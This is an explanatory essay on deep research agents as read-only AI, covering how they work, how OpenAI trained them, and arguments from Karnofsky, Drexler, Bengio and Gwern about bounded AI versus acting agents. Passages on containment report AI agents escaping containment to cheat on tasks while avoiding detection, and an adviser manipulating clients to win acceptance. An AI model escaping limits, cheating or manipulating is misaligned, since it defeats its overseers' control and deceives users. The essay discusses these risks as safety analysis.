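# Deep research agents as a read-only middle ground between AI tools and acting agents

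## What deep research agents do and do not do

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans and runs many searches and page readings by itself, and returns a written report with citations. A run takes minutes, or hours with some products, and the user can do something else in the meantime. The agent uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to a search engine and usually to a tool for running small pieces of code. Google and OpenAI released their versions in the winter of 2024–25, and competitors followed within months. OpenAI aimed its product at people who do research for a living, in fields such as finance and engineering, and also at shoppers choosing a car or a commuter bike. The agent does not buy, book, send or edit anything, and the reader decides what to do with the report.

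Many worries about AI concern systems that act on their own. One old proposal is to build AI that only produces output and leaves the acting to people. The usual objection is that nobody will want such a system once they can buy one that acts. Deep research agents, which are read-only, are a large commercial trial of this proposal. Their success may show that AI confined to producing output is viable. Less comfortingly, it may also show that companies found it convenient to build and sell searching and planning first and add acting later. How to interpret that success depends largely on what exactly the products do.

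### One request from start to finish

OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, a tutorial for software developers, uses a deliberately poor sample request, "help me plan a trip to france". In ChatGPT, a lighter model (GPT-4.1 in the tutorial) handles such a request before the research model starts, with instructions to ask the user the three to six questions that would clear up the most. The tutorial's imaginary user replies that they will spend seven days in Paris and Nice with a friend in August, on less than $1,500 excluding flights, and that they like history, French food and wine, and hiking. The lighter model then rewrites the request and answers as a full brief for the research model. It is instructed to keep every detail, mark as open whatever the user left unsaid, request tables where they would help, and prefer official websites to aggregators.

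Both of these opening steps are part of the product, not the research model itself. Developers can also call the model directly through OpenAI's API, the interface for building a model into other software, where these steps are missing unless the developer adds them. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, the guide for those developers, the model starts its research without asking for missing context or filling it in.

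Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of the field, divide the work that follows into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Planning turns the initial question $q_0$ and the agent's background knowledge $\mathcal{K}$ into a list of subgoals:

$$\mathcal{P} = \mathcal{M}^{\text{plan}}(q_0, \mathcal{K}) = [s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n]$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\text{plan}}$ is the model doing the planning. For the French trip the subgoals might be August room prices in each city, the train fare between them, cheap historical sights, and walks within reach of Nice. (From here on the particulars are an illustration; the kinds of step are the ones OpenAI documents.) In the ChatGPT of late 2026 the user sees the proposed plan and can change it before any research begins, as OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the help page for the feature, explains.

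Each subgoal then becomes a set of search queries:

$$Q_i = \mathcal{M}^{\text{ask}}(\mathcal{P}, s_i, \mathcal{E})$$

The important term is $\mathcal{E}$, the evidence the agent has gathered so far. Because $\mathcal{E}$ is an input, the tenth query can depend on what the ninth page contained. Earlier systems that combined a language model with search, called retrieval-augmented generation, typically ran a fixed sequence of fetching documents that matched the question and then writing an answer from them. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the departure from that sequence as what sets the newer systems apart.

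Suppose the first searches show that a room in Nice in August would use up most of the $1,500. The model can give up on central Nice, look for rooms in a smaller town on the same railway line, and then check when the last train runs, which no one had planned in advance. It also chooses pages step by step. It picks which search results to open, and can look for a particular phrase inside a long page. A log records each of these calls, so a developer can later reconstruct how the model reached its answer.

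Once the model has gathered enough numbers, it may write and run a short Python program, for example to add up the cost of rooms, trains and meals for seven days and compare the total with the budget. The program runs on a machine without internet access. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company's safety document for the first version, gives similarly simple examples, such as calculating the share of gold medals at the 2012 Olympics that went to Sweden. Finally, the model writes the report. Each citation is attached to a specific passage and includes the title and address of its source, so a reader who doubts a hotel price can click through to check it. While the agent works, the user can watch, interrupt, or change which sources it may consult.

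The model chooses the subgoals, queries and pages. It also decides when to abandon a line of inquiry, whether to calculate anything, and what to write. The product supplies the clarifying step and the citations, and determines which tools the model can use. Developers can also cap the total number of tool calls, which OpenAI recommends as the main way to limit cost and delay.

OpenAI's research models accept only web search, search over stored files, the Python tool, and outside data sources connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to data and tools. An MCP source must offer exactly two operations, one that searches and one that fetches a document. OpenAI also requires developers to turn off human approval for these operations. Its stated reason is that both are read-only and a person's review would add little. The model is given this freedom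 from step-by-step supervision because it cannot change anything.

### How OpenAI trained the first version

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. The company built new sets of browsing tasks for this training. Some had a known correct answer, typically information that takes many steps to find. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a written list of what a good response should contain. According to the system card, a second model that reasons step by step graded each response against the answer or the rubric.

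This kind of practice taught the model to search, click, scroll, read files, use Python, combine many sources, and backtrack. A reward based on the final response can teach backtracking without anyone specifying a correct route in advance, because an agent that keeps searching in the wrong place produces a worse answer and gets a lower score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), credits the training with the model's ability to carry out many steps in sequence and change course when it finds new information. In the company's own tests, the model did better the more tool calls it could make.

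On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, the new model scored 26.6% in February 2025, against 9.1% for o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. The new model also had a browser and Python, so the gap does not show how much the underlying model alone had improved, though this hardly matters for a product designed to look things up.

At launch, the agent could access the open web and any files the user uploaded. Its Python tool ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet connection. OpenAI also blocked the model from visiting web addresses it had made up, to help prevent leaks of private data. OpenAI planned to add connections to subscription databases and companies' internal documents later. Each run took between 5 and 30 minutes.

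### Launches, and the versions of late 2026

Google was the first large company to release a deep research agent, Gemini Deep Research, in December 2024. OpenAI followed on February 2, 2025, and Perplexity's Deep Research and Grok DeepSearch, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, came out the same month, according to Huang and colleagues. Anthropic added a research feature to its assistant Claude later in 2025.

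The versions on sale in late 2026 follow the same pattern with stronger models. OpenAI's agent runs by default on the company's latest models and can read from apps the user has connected, such as Google Drive or SharePoint. OpenAI states that the agent uses only the read actions of those apps. Since September 9, 2026, it has also been available in ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's products for longer office and programming tasks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. In April 2026, Google replaced its earlier developer preview with two agents built on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* describes the plain version as favouring speed and Max as suited to jobs that can run overnight, such as a background check on a company that an analyst needs by morning.

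### Tools, oracles and agents

*Tool AI* informs a person's decision and leaves the action to that person. An *oracle* is an AI confined to answering questions. An *acting agent* can change things outside the conversation, for example by sending email, buying goods or editing files. ChatGPT Work is an acting agent. Since August 2026 it has been able to log in to some websites with the user's help and book an appointment or sign up for an electricity plan there, though it asks for confirmation before it completes a reservation or a payment. OpenAI's "dots" go further by working toward a goal between conversations. The *ChatGPT release notes* for September 29, 2026 describe them as always-on agents, each with its own computer in the cloud.

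*Read-only access* is permission to retrieve information from a website or account but not to change anything there. *Output-only design* is a property of a whole system, whose only intended effect on the world is the text or file it gives its user. Read-only access to one account does not make a system output-only. An assistant with read-only access to a mailbox may still hold a credit card number and a browser to use it in. An output-only system needs to be read-only on every site and account it uses. The definition includes the word "intended" because a program that reads the web has to send requests to other people's computers, which is also an effect on the world.

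A deep research agent chooses its own steps, as an agent does, but delivers only a report, as a tool does. To its user it looks much like an oracle that takes a question and returns an answer, but it spends half an hour making decisions that no person reviews one by one. Particular products are read-only, but the term as researchers use it does not require this. Huang and colleagues define deep research agents by their planning, tool use and comprehensive outputs for research tasks, without requiring that they take no actions in the world, and their list includes ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that can also operate websites.

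Much of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which suggests both that a system works unsupervised and that it can affect things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate these two properties on separate scales, alongside scales for the complexity of a system's goals and the range of its tasks. Autonomy runs from A.0 to A.5. At A.2, a system handles a range of tasks while a person stays engaged and ready to take over. At A.3, it does most of the work independently but relies on the person for critical decisions. At A.5, it needs no oversight.

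Their other scale, efficacy, runs from E.0 to E.5 and measures a system's power to affect its environment. The score depends on how much the system can change and on whether the environment is simulated (like a board game), mediated, or physical. In a "mediated" environment, every effect on the outside world passes through a human being who interprets the output or acts on it. A system that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. Constrained impact in a simulation scores E.1, and each step up in impact, or from simulated to mediated to physical, adds one point. As an illustration, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars.

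They rate four systems and no deep research agent, so the middle row here is an inference from their definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, the Go-playing program | A.3 | E.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 |
| Deep research agent (inferred) | A.3 | E.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 |

The autonomy rating is fairly well supported. The agent does most of the work alone and depends on the user to answer clarifying questions and approve the plan, which is close to the wording of A.3. A run that a developer starts through the API arguably belongs a level higher, because no person gives input between the request and the report.

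Efficacy is harder to rate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give E.2 to ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot that could take no action online, because its answers can influence what people think and decide. A cited report can do that at least as well, so E.0, "observation only", is too low for a deep research agent, even though the agent is read-only. If a fund manager or a health ministry relies on the report, one could defend E.3, for intermediate impact in a mediated environment. The scale would then no longer separate the deep research agent from Claude with tools, although the first works through a reader and the second can also act directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels as rough heuristics, so a difference of one level should not matter much. The scheme does show that high autonomy can go with little direct power, as with AlphaGo, which chooses every move itself and affects only the game.

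They also observe that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on the tools around it. For example, OpenAI's developer guide says that the research models work only with a short list of tools, and it advises developers who need others to use the ordinary o3 model, a close relative of the one behind the first deep research agent. That model accepts other tools and can also do research over many steps. The low efficacy rating therefore applies to the product as configured, and a company can raise it by changing the tool list.

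### Three senses of "viable"

"Viable" can mean three things for this kind of AI, and a product could be viable in one sense but not the others.

A product is commercially viable if customers buy it. But companies sell deep research in subscriptions that include many other features, so it is unclear whether customers are paying for research without action or use it only because it is included.

A read-only research product is competitively viable if it survives alongside products that act. For the French trip, its competitor is an assistant that finds the same hotel and then books it. A research product that gains the power to send messages and make purchases has not survived as a read-only product, even if it keeps its name and users. It is unclear whether the limits hold once the same company sells both kinds of product.

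For safety, the relevant sense of "middle ground" is whether the read-only design lowers risk. Preventing the agent from buying anything clearly helps, because it rules out mistaken purchases. But the agent still sends requests to strangers' websites while it has access to whatever the user has told it, and someone may act on its report. How much harm does the restriction remove, and how much does it only shift to the agent's browsing and to the people who use its report?

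## The case that they show bounded AI can succeed

The optimistic view is that the read-only restriction prevents a good deal of harm and takes little away from customers. Much of what people want from an AI agent is finding and weighing information. A person can then usually take the last step easily, such as booking the room. A product that stops at the report can therefore earn most of what an acting agent would, at less risk. On this view, deep research agents are a popular early example of *bounded AI*, meaning AI whose makers deliberately limit its powers, goals or working time.

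The main proposals for bounded AI do not use the success of deep research as evidence. Two appeared years before the products, and the others in early 2025, too soon to know how well the products would sell. Applying the proposals to deep research is an inference, and it fits some of them much better than others.

### Finding and weighing

Holden Karnofsky gave an early version of the first step in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One objection was that the institute assumed any very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays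 the best one. If he disliked the route, he could change the settings and look at another.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that share their first step. Given a data set $D$, each calculates which action $A$ would maximise some quantity $P$:

$$A^* = \arg\max_A P(A; D)$$

An agent then carries out $A^*$, while a tool explains it to the user, including its likely effects and which other actions scored well. The hard part is the first step, which both share, so a programmer who wants a tool only has to change the second. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. He guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence in general would too.

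If he was right, a tool can offer nearly everything an agent can, except the work of the last step. For the French trip, that work is small. The agent might spend half an hour comparing towns and train times, and the traveller would then need perhaps ten minutes to book.

An example from Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, suggests that the French trip is not a special case. To illustrate an ideal AI agent, the team, from the AI company Hugging Face, imagined a user who asks for help writing a great paper for ICML, a machine learning conference. The agent finds highly cited ICML papers, looks up AI agents on the internet, and writes an outline. A deep research agent can do all of that without the power to change anything online. One example doesn't show where the value of agents lies, though, and Mitchell and colleagues also mention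 agents that organise meetings and post on social media.

K. Eric Drexler made the economic version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each developed for a task such as translation or engineering design, rather than as a single general agent that rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover anything a general agent could do. Customers pay for the translation or the design, and in Drexler's view a self-improving general agent would add risk without adding anything they want to buy.

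### Leaving the last step to a person

The second step holds only if people can act on good information without losing much by the delay. Drexler thought this depended on the kind of decision. In missile guidance and high-frequency trading, a person is too slow, and competition will push people to hand over control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually leave more time. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, Drexler reasoned, it can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can still scan a short list and choose. Most deep research jobs inform decisions that leave time for this. A user who has waited half an hour for a report on a company can probably spare another ten minutes to decide whether to invest in it.

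The delay can be useful. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm, which they date to 1980, in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. A product that only writes a report always leaves room for such a check. But the reader may not have other systems to compare, only the report and its links.

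Human choice also protects people less if the system learns to steer it. Drexler's answer was to change what the adviser optimises. Suppose an adviser gives advice $a$, the client follows it with probability $p(a)$, and $U$ measures how well things turn out. An adviser that optimises for results maximises

$$E[U \mid a] = p(a)\,E[U \mid a, \text{followed}] + (1-p(a))\,E[U \mid a, \text{ignored}]$$

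If following the advice leads to a better outcome than ignoring it, the adviser can increase this total by raising the probability of acceptance, $p(a)$, for instance by playing down a drawback. Drexler proposed optimising only $E[U \mid a, \text{followed}]$, which leaves out $p(a)$, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

OpenAI's published account of its training is compatible with this, because the reward did not depend on whether a reader later acted. But Drexler warned that competition could bring the pressure back. If developers succeed by increasing demand for their systems' output, advice that appeals to people may beat advice that helps them.

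The argument is weakest for jobs where most of the work is in the last steps, which a read-only agent leaves to the user. Someone who needs to move forty meetings gains little from a well-researched list of new times, because most of the work is sending the forty messages. So "most of the value" can be true only of tasks that require a lot of research for each decision. There are many such tasks, but their share of the market is an empirical question. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued more broadly that AI systems free to act will outcompete those that only advise.

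### Handing over less control

The third step is that stopping at the report lowers risk. Mitchell and colleagues make the general case that people face more risk as they give a system more control. They divide AI systems into five levels:

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect the program's course | Everything |
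| Router | Chooses between paths in the program | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and its inputs | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses each step and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues then considered how values such as privacy, safety and accuracy fare as autonomy increases. Some of the worst risks come from what a system can access. An agent that can use its owner's bank account to shop can also empty the account. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block contact with third parties. At the fifth, the agent may create security holes that its developers never foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit in that level and recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

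A deep research agent belongs at the fourth level because it chooses its own searches and decides when it has read enough. It also writes and runs Python, but this doesn't put it at the fifth level, full autonomy, which Mitchell and colleagues define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". OpenAI's Python tool runs in a sandbox, which is such a constraint.

This makes deep research one of the systems they would allow, though their scale gives no reason to prefer it to an acting agent. An assistant that can pay bills through a fixed set of functions is also at the fourth level. The levels are based on who decides what happens next, so a payment and a search can be at the same level. The bank account example does favour read-only products, because it depends on what the agent is connected to. Some risks are present at every level. For example, language models produce false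 statements that look correct, even in products that only write reports.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws a different line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He opposes building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and favours powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Deep research agents are an awkward case for him because they take questions on almost any subject and run on some of the most capable models available. Whether they count as tools therefore depends on whether half an hour of unsupervised reading is autonomous in the sense that worries him.

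These disagreements come partly from treating "bounded" as one property. A developer can limit how long a system works, what it can do, or what it is trying to achieve, and a deep research agent is limited to very different degrees in these three ways.

### Limiting running time

Drexler's services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He wanted this for safety as well as economic reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that many different goals give an AI reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with almost anything. Drexler pointed out that they help only when the goal extends far enough into the future. A system that has to translate one sentence gains nothing by still existing next year. Developers who optimise for speed and cost would tend to eliminate any effort it wasted on survival.

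A deep research agent fits this description well. It takes one question, works for a limited time, and finishes with one report. Acquiring money or keeping itself switched on would not improve a report on hotels in Nice, for example. Training the agent with reinforcement learning is consistent with the description, because Drexler regarded that method as a good way to build components for particular tasks. He distinguished the training system, whose changes are guided by rewards, from the finished agent, which in his view need not value those rewards.

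Yet this is weaker evidence for read-only AI than it seems, because Drexler's services are allowed to act. His examples include self-driving cars. An assistant that books one hotel room and then stops is also a bounded service. If every customer switched from research products to booking assistants, the case for AI that stops at the report would be weaker, even though Drexler's model would still hold.

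He did single out write access in one warning. He asked readers to imagine a system driven by reinforcement learning that has read and write access to the internet and aims to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from a falling share price. Deep research has neither an open-ended objective nor intended write access, so the example cannot show which of the two matters more.

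Time limits are also easy to relax. Google already sells a version of its agent for overnight jobs, and that version is still bounded. OpenAI's always-on dots are much further from Drexler's translation system.

### Limiting affordances

The clearest argument for restricting what a system can do comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his co-authors were mainly concerned that people could lose control of very capable agents. They define agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals, and they treat agency as a matter of degree with three "pillars":

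- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system and the freedom it has to change the world.
- *Goal-directedness* is the pursuit of goals. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing.
- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, including by reasoning.

The strongest argument for read-only products in this literature comes from Bengio and colleagues. They claim that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of these would be enough to deal with most kinds of loss of control. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world at all. If they are right, a developer can train a capable, goal-directed researcher and rely for safety only on restricting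 what it can do.

A deep research agent is not sealed off from the outside world. Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI in a sealed computing environment has some affordances, because it can influence the people who operate it, and that internet access greatly widens them. A deep research agent sends requests to websites and writes for a reader, so the product reduces affordances without removing them.

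Karnofsky had answered an earlier form of this worry from critics who said that a tool might need to gather data before it could score its options, and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its data set as fixed, though it could perhaps have a short, preset list of safe actions for collecting more, such as calling Google's search interface. Beyond those, it would recommend what other data to collect and explain why. People could gradually give it more freedom by no longer reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

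OpenAI's rule that outside data sources may offer only search and fetch looks a lot like Karnofsky's approach. But Karnofsky wanted experiments to justify each removal of human review, while OpenAI justifies skipping approval on the grounds that the operations are read-only.

In other respects, a deep research agent falls short of Karnofsky's description of a tool. Unlike Google Maps, which scores routes by rules that programmers wrote, the agent relies on a language model to decide what to search for next, and nobody wrote down the process the model follows. The agent's report also need not show how the rejected options scored. Karnofsky also said that a tool has no overarching "want", which is harder to say of a model whose training rewarded success.

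### Limiting goals

Bengio and colleagues rely on the system's design as well as its affordances. Their proposed *Scientist AI* combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer $Y$ given a question $X$. Each query has one correct probability according to the world model, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the listener. Asked whether a traveller will find a room in Nice under $100 on a given night in August, it might return 0.15. It would not go on to consider a smaller town along the railway line unless someone asked about that too.

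The deep research agent tries the smaller town because OpenAI trained it to. Bengio and colleagues do not count a language model that has only learned to predict text as goal-directed, but they say that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make it so. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded good final responses, which gives the model something very like a preference for one result over another. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, then, deep research is intelligent and goal-directed but has restricted affordances, whereas Scientist AI has restricted affordances and is meant to have no goals.

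Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build such a system. Its safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is stricter still. The paper requires training to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that the effects of releasing a prediction never influence which predictor the training selects. The training objective may depend only on a fixed data set and the prior, the system's starting assumptions. The data set also records most ordinary text as claims that somebody made. If a hotel says it is five minutes from the beach, the data set records that the hotel said so, and the system still has to estimate the real distance.

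Their central result is a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm undetected, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many queries. Such patterns should be rare among possible predictors, and consequence-invariant training has no direct reason to look for them. As a further protection, a guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event $H$ if the system answers with its probability if the system stays silent, and withholds the answer when

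$$\log\frac{Q(H \mid \text{answer})}{1-Q(H \mid \text{answer})} - \log\frac{Q(H \mid \text{silence})}{1-Q(H \mid \text{silence})} > \alpha$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate and $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set. If answering raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, for example, the difference would be about 0.7.

Deep research fails the training requirement because the model learned from its own attempts at browsing and not from a fixed data set, so the proof wouldn't cover a deep research agent. But as far as OpenAI has described the process, nothing rewarded the model for what happened after someone read a report, which avoids the kind of feedback that worries LawZero most.

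The two designs also place agency in different parts of the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate, auditable code handles any searching or tool use the wider system needs. In a deep research agent, the model itself decides what to search for, and the surrounding software only limits how it can search.

This matters because a restriction on affordances depends on the software that enforces it. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. A read-only limit is also a form of containment. If a goal-directed model is capable enough to find a gap in it, the model's real affordances include whatever it can reach through that gap. A system without goals would have no reason to look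 for one. Bengio and colleagues restrict two pillars, although they think restricting one would be enough, because they consider redundancy essential in safety.

Scientist AI has its own weak point, which its designers acknowledge. A user could make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out each answer with other software, and feeding back the results. LawZero's 2026 argument therefore covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of it.

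Scientist AI also has not faced the commercial test that deep research has. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a profile of the organisation. In September 2026, Canada committed C$150 million to the project and Germany announced €100 million, as TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported. Funding from governments and donors, who may have excellent reasons to pay for a safer design, does not show that customers would choose it. LawZero expects researchers to use Scientist AI to generate hypotheses, which would put it in competition with deep research products. However, the 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts without giving a finished algorithm. The commercial success of deep research is therefore some evidence that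 an AI with restricted actions can sell, but almost none that an AI without goals could.

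## The case that they were a step toward acting agents

The less hopeful view is that deep research agents are half-finished products, and that they were read-only merely because development had got no further by early 2025.

The main argument for expecting agents to replace tools predates deep research products. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, Gwern answered proposals such as Karnofsky's with two claims. The first is that agents are better than tools at acting, because they don't have to wait for a human. The second is that they are also better at answering questions, because they can choose what to look at and what to compute next.

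### The cost of waiting for a person

The claim about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If a person takes a share $h$ of the total time, and the machine's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

$S$ never exceeds $1/h$, however large $k$ becomes. In Gwern's example, a person who oversees a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision. The firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the program gets, while a rival that removes the person has no such limit.

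Suppose that planning the French trip by hand takes five hours of research and ten minutes of booking, so booking is about 3% of the traveller's work. If a deep research agent replaces the five hours with perhaps ten minutes of reading, booking becomes half of the remaining work. Better research therefore increases the share of the remaining work that only an acting agent can remove, although booking still takes ten minutes. Someone who goes to France once a year may not want to give an agent their credit card to save ten minutes, but a travel agency with ten thousand such bookings a year would save more than 1,600 hours of staff time.

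People also add mistakes. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players won by choosing well among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People who merely approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to judge them, like drivers who follow satellite navigation.

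Gwern argues more broadly that customers never wanted advice. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, but Gwern replies that people really want "to be at our destination without doing any driving". Laws or the fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents. Otherwise, Gwern expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short essay on the same theme, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on competition. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. For example, a tool might sensibly advise a traveller who wants the cheapest room in Nice to let an AI watch prices and book when they fall.

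Deep research doesn't test the claim about acting, because it never acts. Its popularity in 2025 doesn't count against Gwern either, since the acting agents of the time were weak. *Introducing Operator*, OpenAI's January 2025 launch post for its web-acting agent, says that Operator asked the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. Six months later, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford, who had led OpenAI's work on deep research, called picking a date on a calendar "just the hardest task" for acting agents. A fair test would need acting agents that work well and compete for the same customers.

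### Ten fixed pages and ten chosen ones

The claim about answering questions is less obvious. It starts from the fact that some information is worth much more than the rest. A classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat will learn more from a second cat than from a hundredth dog. A medical trial that can stop once the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a preset size. In one of Gwern's examples, which comes close to deep research, a program trained by reinforcement learning queries a search engine for the images or videos that a classifier would learn most from.

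A question from deep research's training shows how much the choice of pages can matter. OpenAI (2025) presented it at an event for members of its user forum. The model had to find a paper published at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, between 2018 and 2023. The paper's first two authors had to be from Google Research, the third from New York University, and the last from both Google Research and Brown University.

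A fixed search sends this description to a search engine and answers from the ten best matches. Hardly any page will match, because a paper lists names and institutions but doesn't include a description like this one. The results will probably be about the conference, or about Google Research in general.

An adaptive search might start by asking who works at both Google Research and Brown. A staff page gives a few names. One of the names leads to a list of publications, which includes some EMNLP papers, and the agent can look up their other authors. Nobody could have written the later queries in advance, because they contain names from the earlier pages. (Edward Sun, a researcher on the team, described a more laborious route, in which the model collects all the conference's papers with a program, extracts the authors and then searches for their affiliations.)

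As a hypothetical example, suppose a search has three steps with ten options at each, so that one of $10^3 = 1{,}000$ candidate pages holds the answer. If the search engine cannot rank these pages from the original description, ten pages chosen in advance have a $10/1{,}000$, or 1%, chance of including the answer. If every page shows which option to take next, an adaptive search needs only $\log_{10} 1{,}000 = 3$ pages.

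Real pages can mislead, of course. If each one has only an 80% chance of pointing the right way, and the agent never turns back, it succeeds with a probability of $0.8^3$, or about 51%. But it has seven pages to spare. If it recognises each dead end and tries again, it needs only three good pages out of ten:

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{2} \binom{10}{i}\, 0.8^{\,i}\, 0.2^{\,10-i} > 99.9\%$$

Most of the benefit of the spare pages therefore depends on noticing a dead end, which OpenAI's training rewarded. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result. On a simple learning problem, a learner that chooses its own examples needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ of them to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, rather than on the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

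Deep research supports this claim fairly well. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* is a February 2025 interview with Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product together. Tobin had previously worked at a startup that built agents in the usual way, in which a person lays out a graph of operations and a language model handles some of the steps. This produced prototypes quickly, but they failed in real use because nobody could foresee every situation and the models had not been trained on the specific decisions the graph left to them. Deep research has no such graph, and Fulford said "it's all driven by the model itself."

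The comparison with earlier systems is confounded because deep research also ran on a version of o3, OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model at the time. When the interviewers asked how much of the product's quality came from live web access and how much from the model's reasoning, Fulford said it was "definitely a combination".

The ability came only partly from choosing. Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Tobin made a similar point with an analogy from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherries on top. Tobin said that researchers in 2015 and 2016 were trying to add the cherries before they had the cake. The cake here is a language model that learned to predict a huge, fixed body of text, which is close to what Gwern means by a tool. Practice on a much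 smaller set of tasks then taught the model how to search.

### How much of this requires acting

Gwern's claim about answering questions is a weaker argument against read-only AI than the essay's title suggests. Most of the choices the essay describes change nothing outside the computer. A read-only agent can also decide which part of its input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, or which examples to learn from. Deep research is already largely an agent in Gwern's sense, but the argument for letting a model choose its own steps does not justify letting it change things on other people's websites. Tobin advised developers to treat the two separately, letting the model find its own strategy but writing a rule such as which database it must not touch into ordinary code.

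The essay also has what it calls a "trivial proof", which does cover acting. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so whatever a tool can do, an agent can do too:

$$\max_{\pi \in \text{Agent}} V(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \text{Tool}} V(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of behaving and $V$ is how well it turns out. The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. A customer chooses between actual products, and the agent on sale may have learned this badly.

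ChatGPT agent, the July 2025 product that joined deep research to Operator, illustrates both the proof and its limits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports a score of 68.9% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. That was 17.4 percentage points above deep research. Because the new product also had a newer model and several new tools, we can't tell how much of the gain came from being able to click and type. The announcement also suggests the original deep research to people who prefer it, because it gives more detailed responses by default. The agent could presumably have written longer reports, as the proof implies, but it didn't do so by default.

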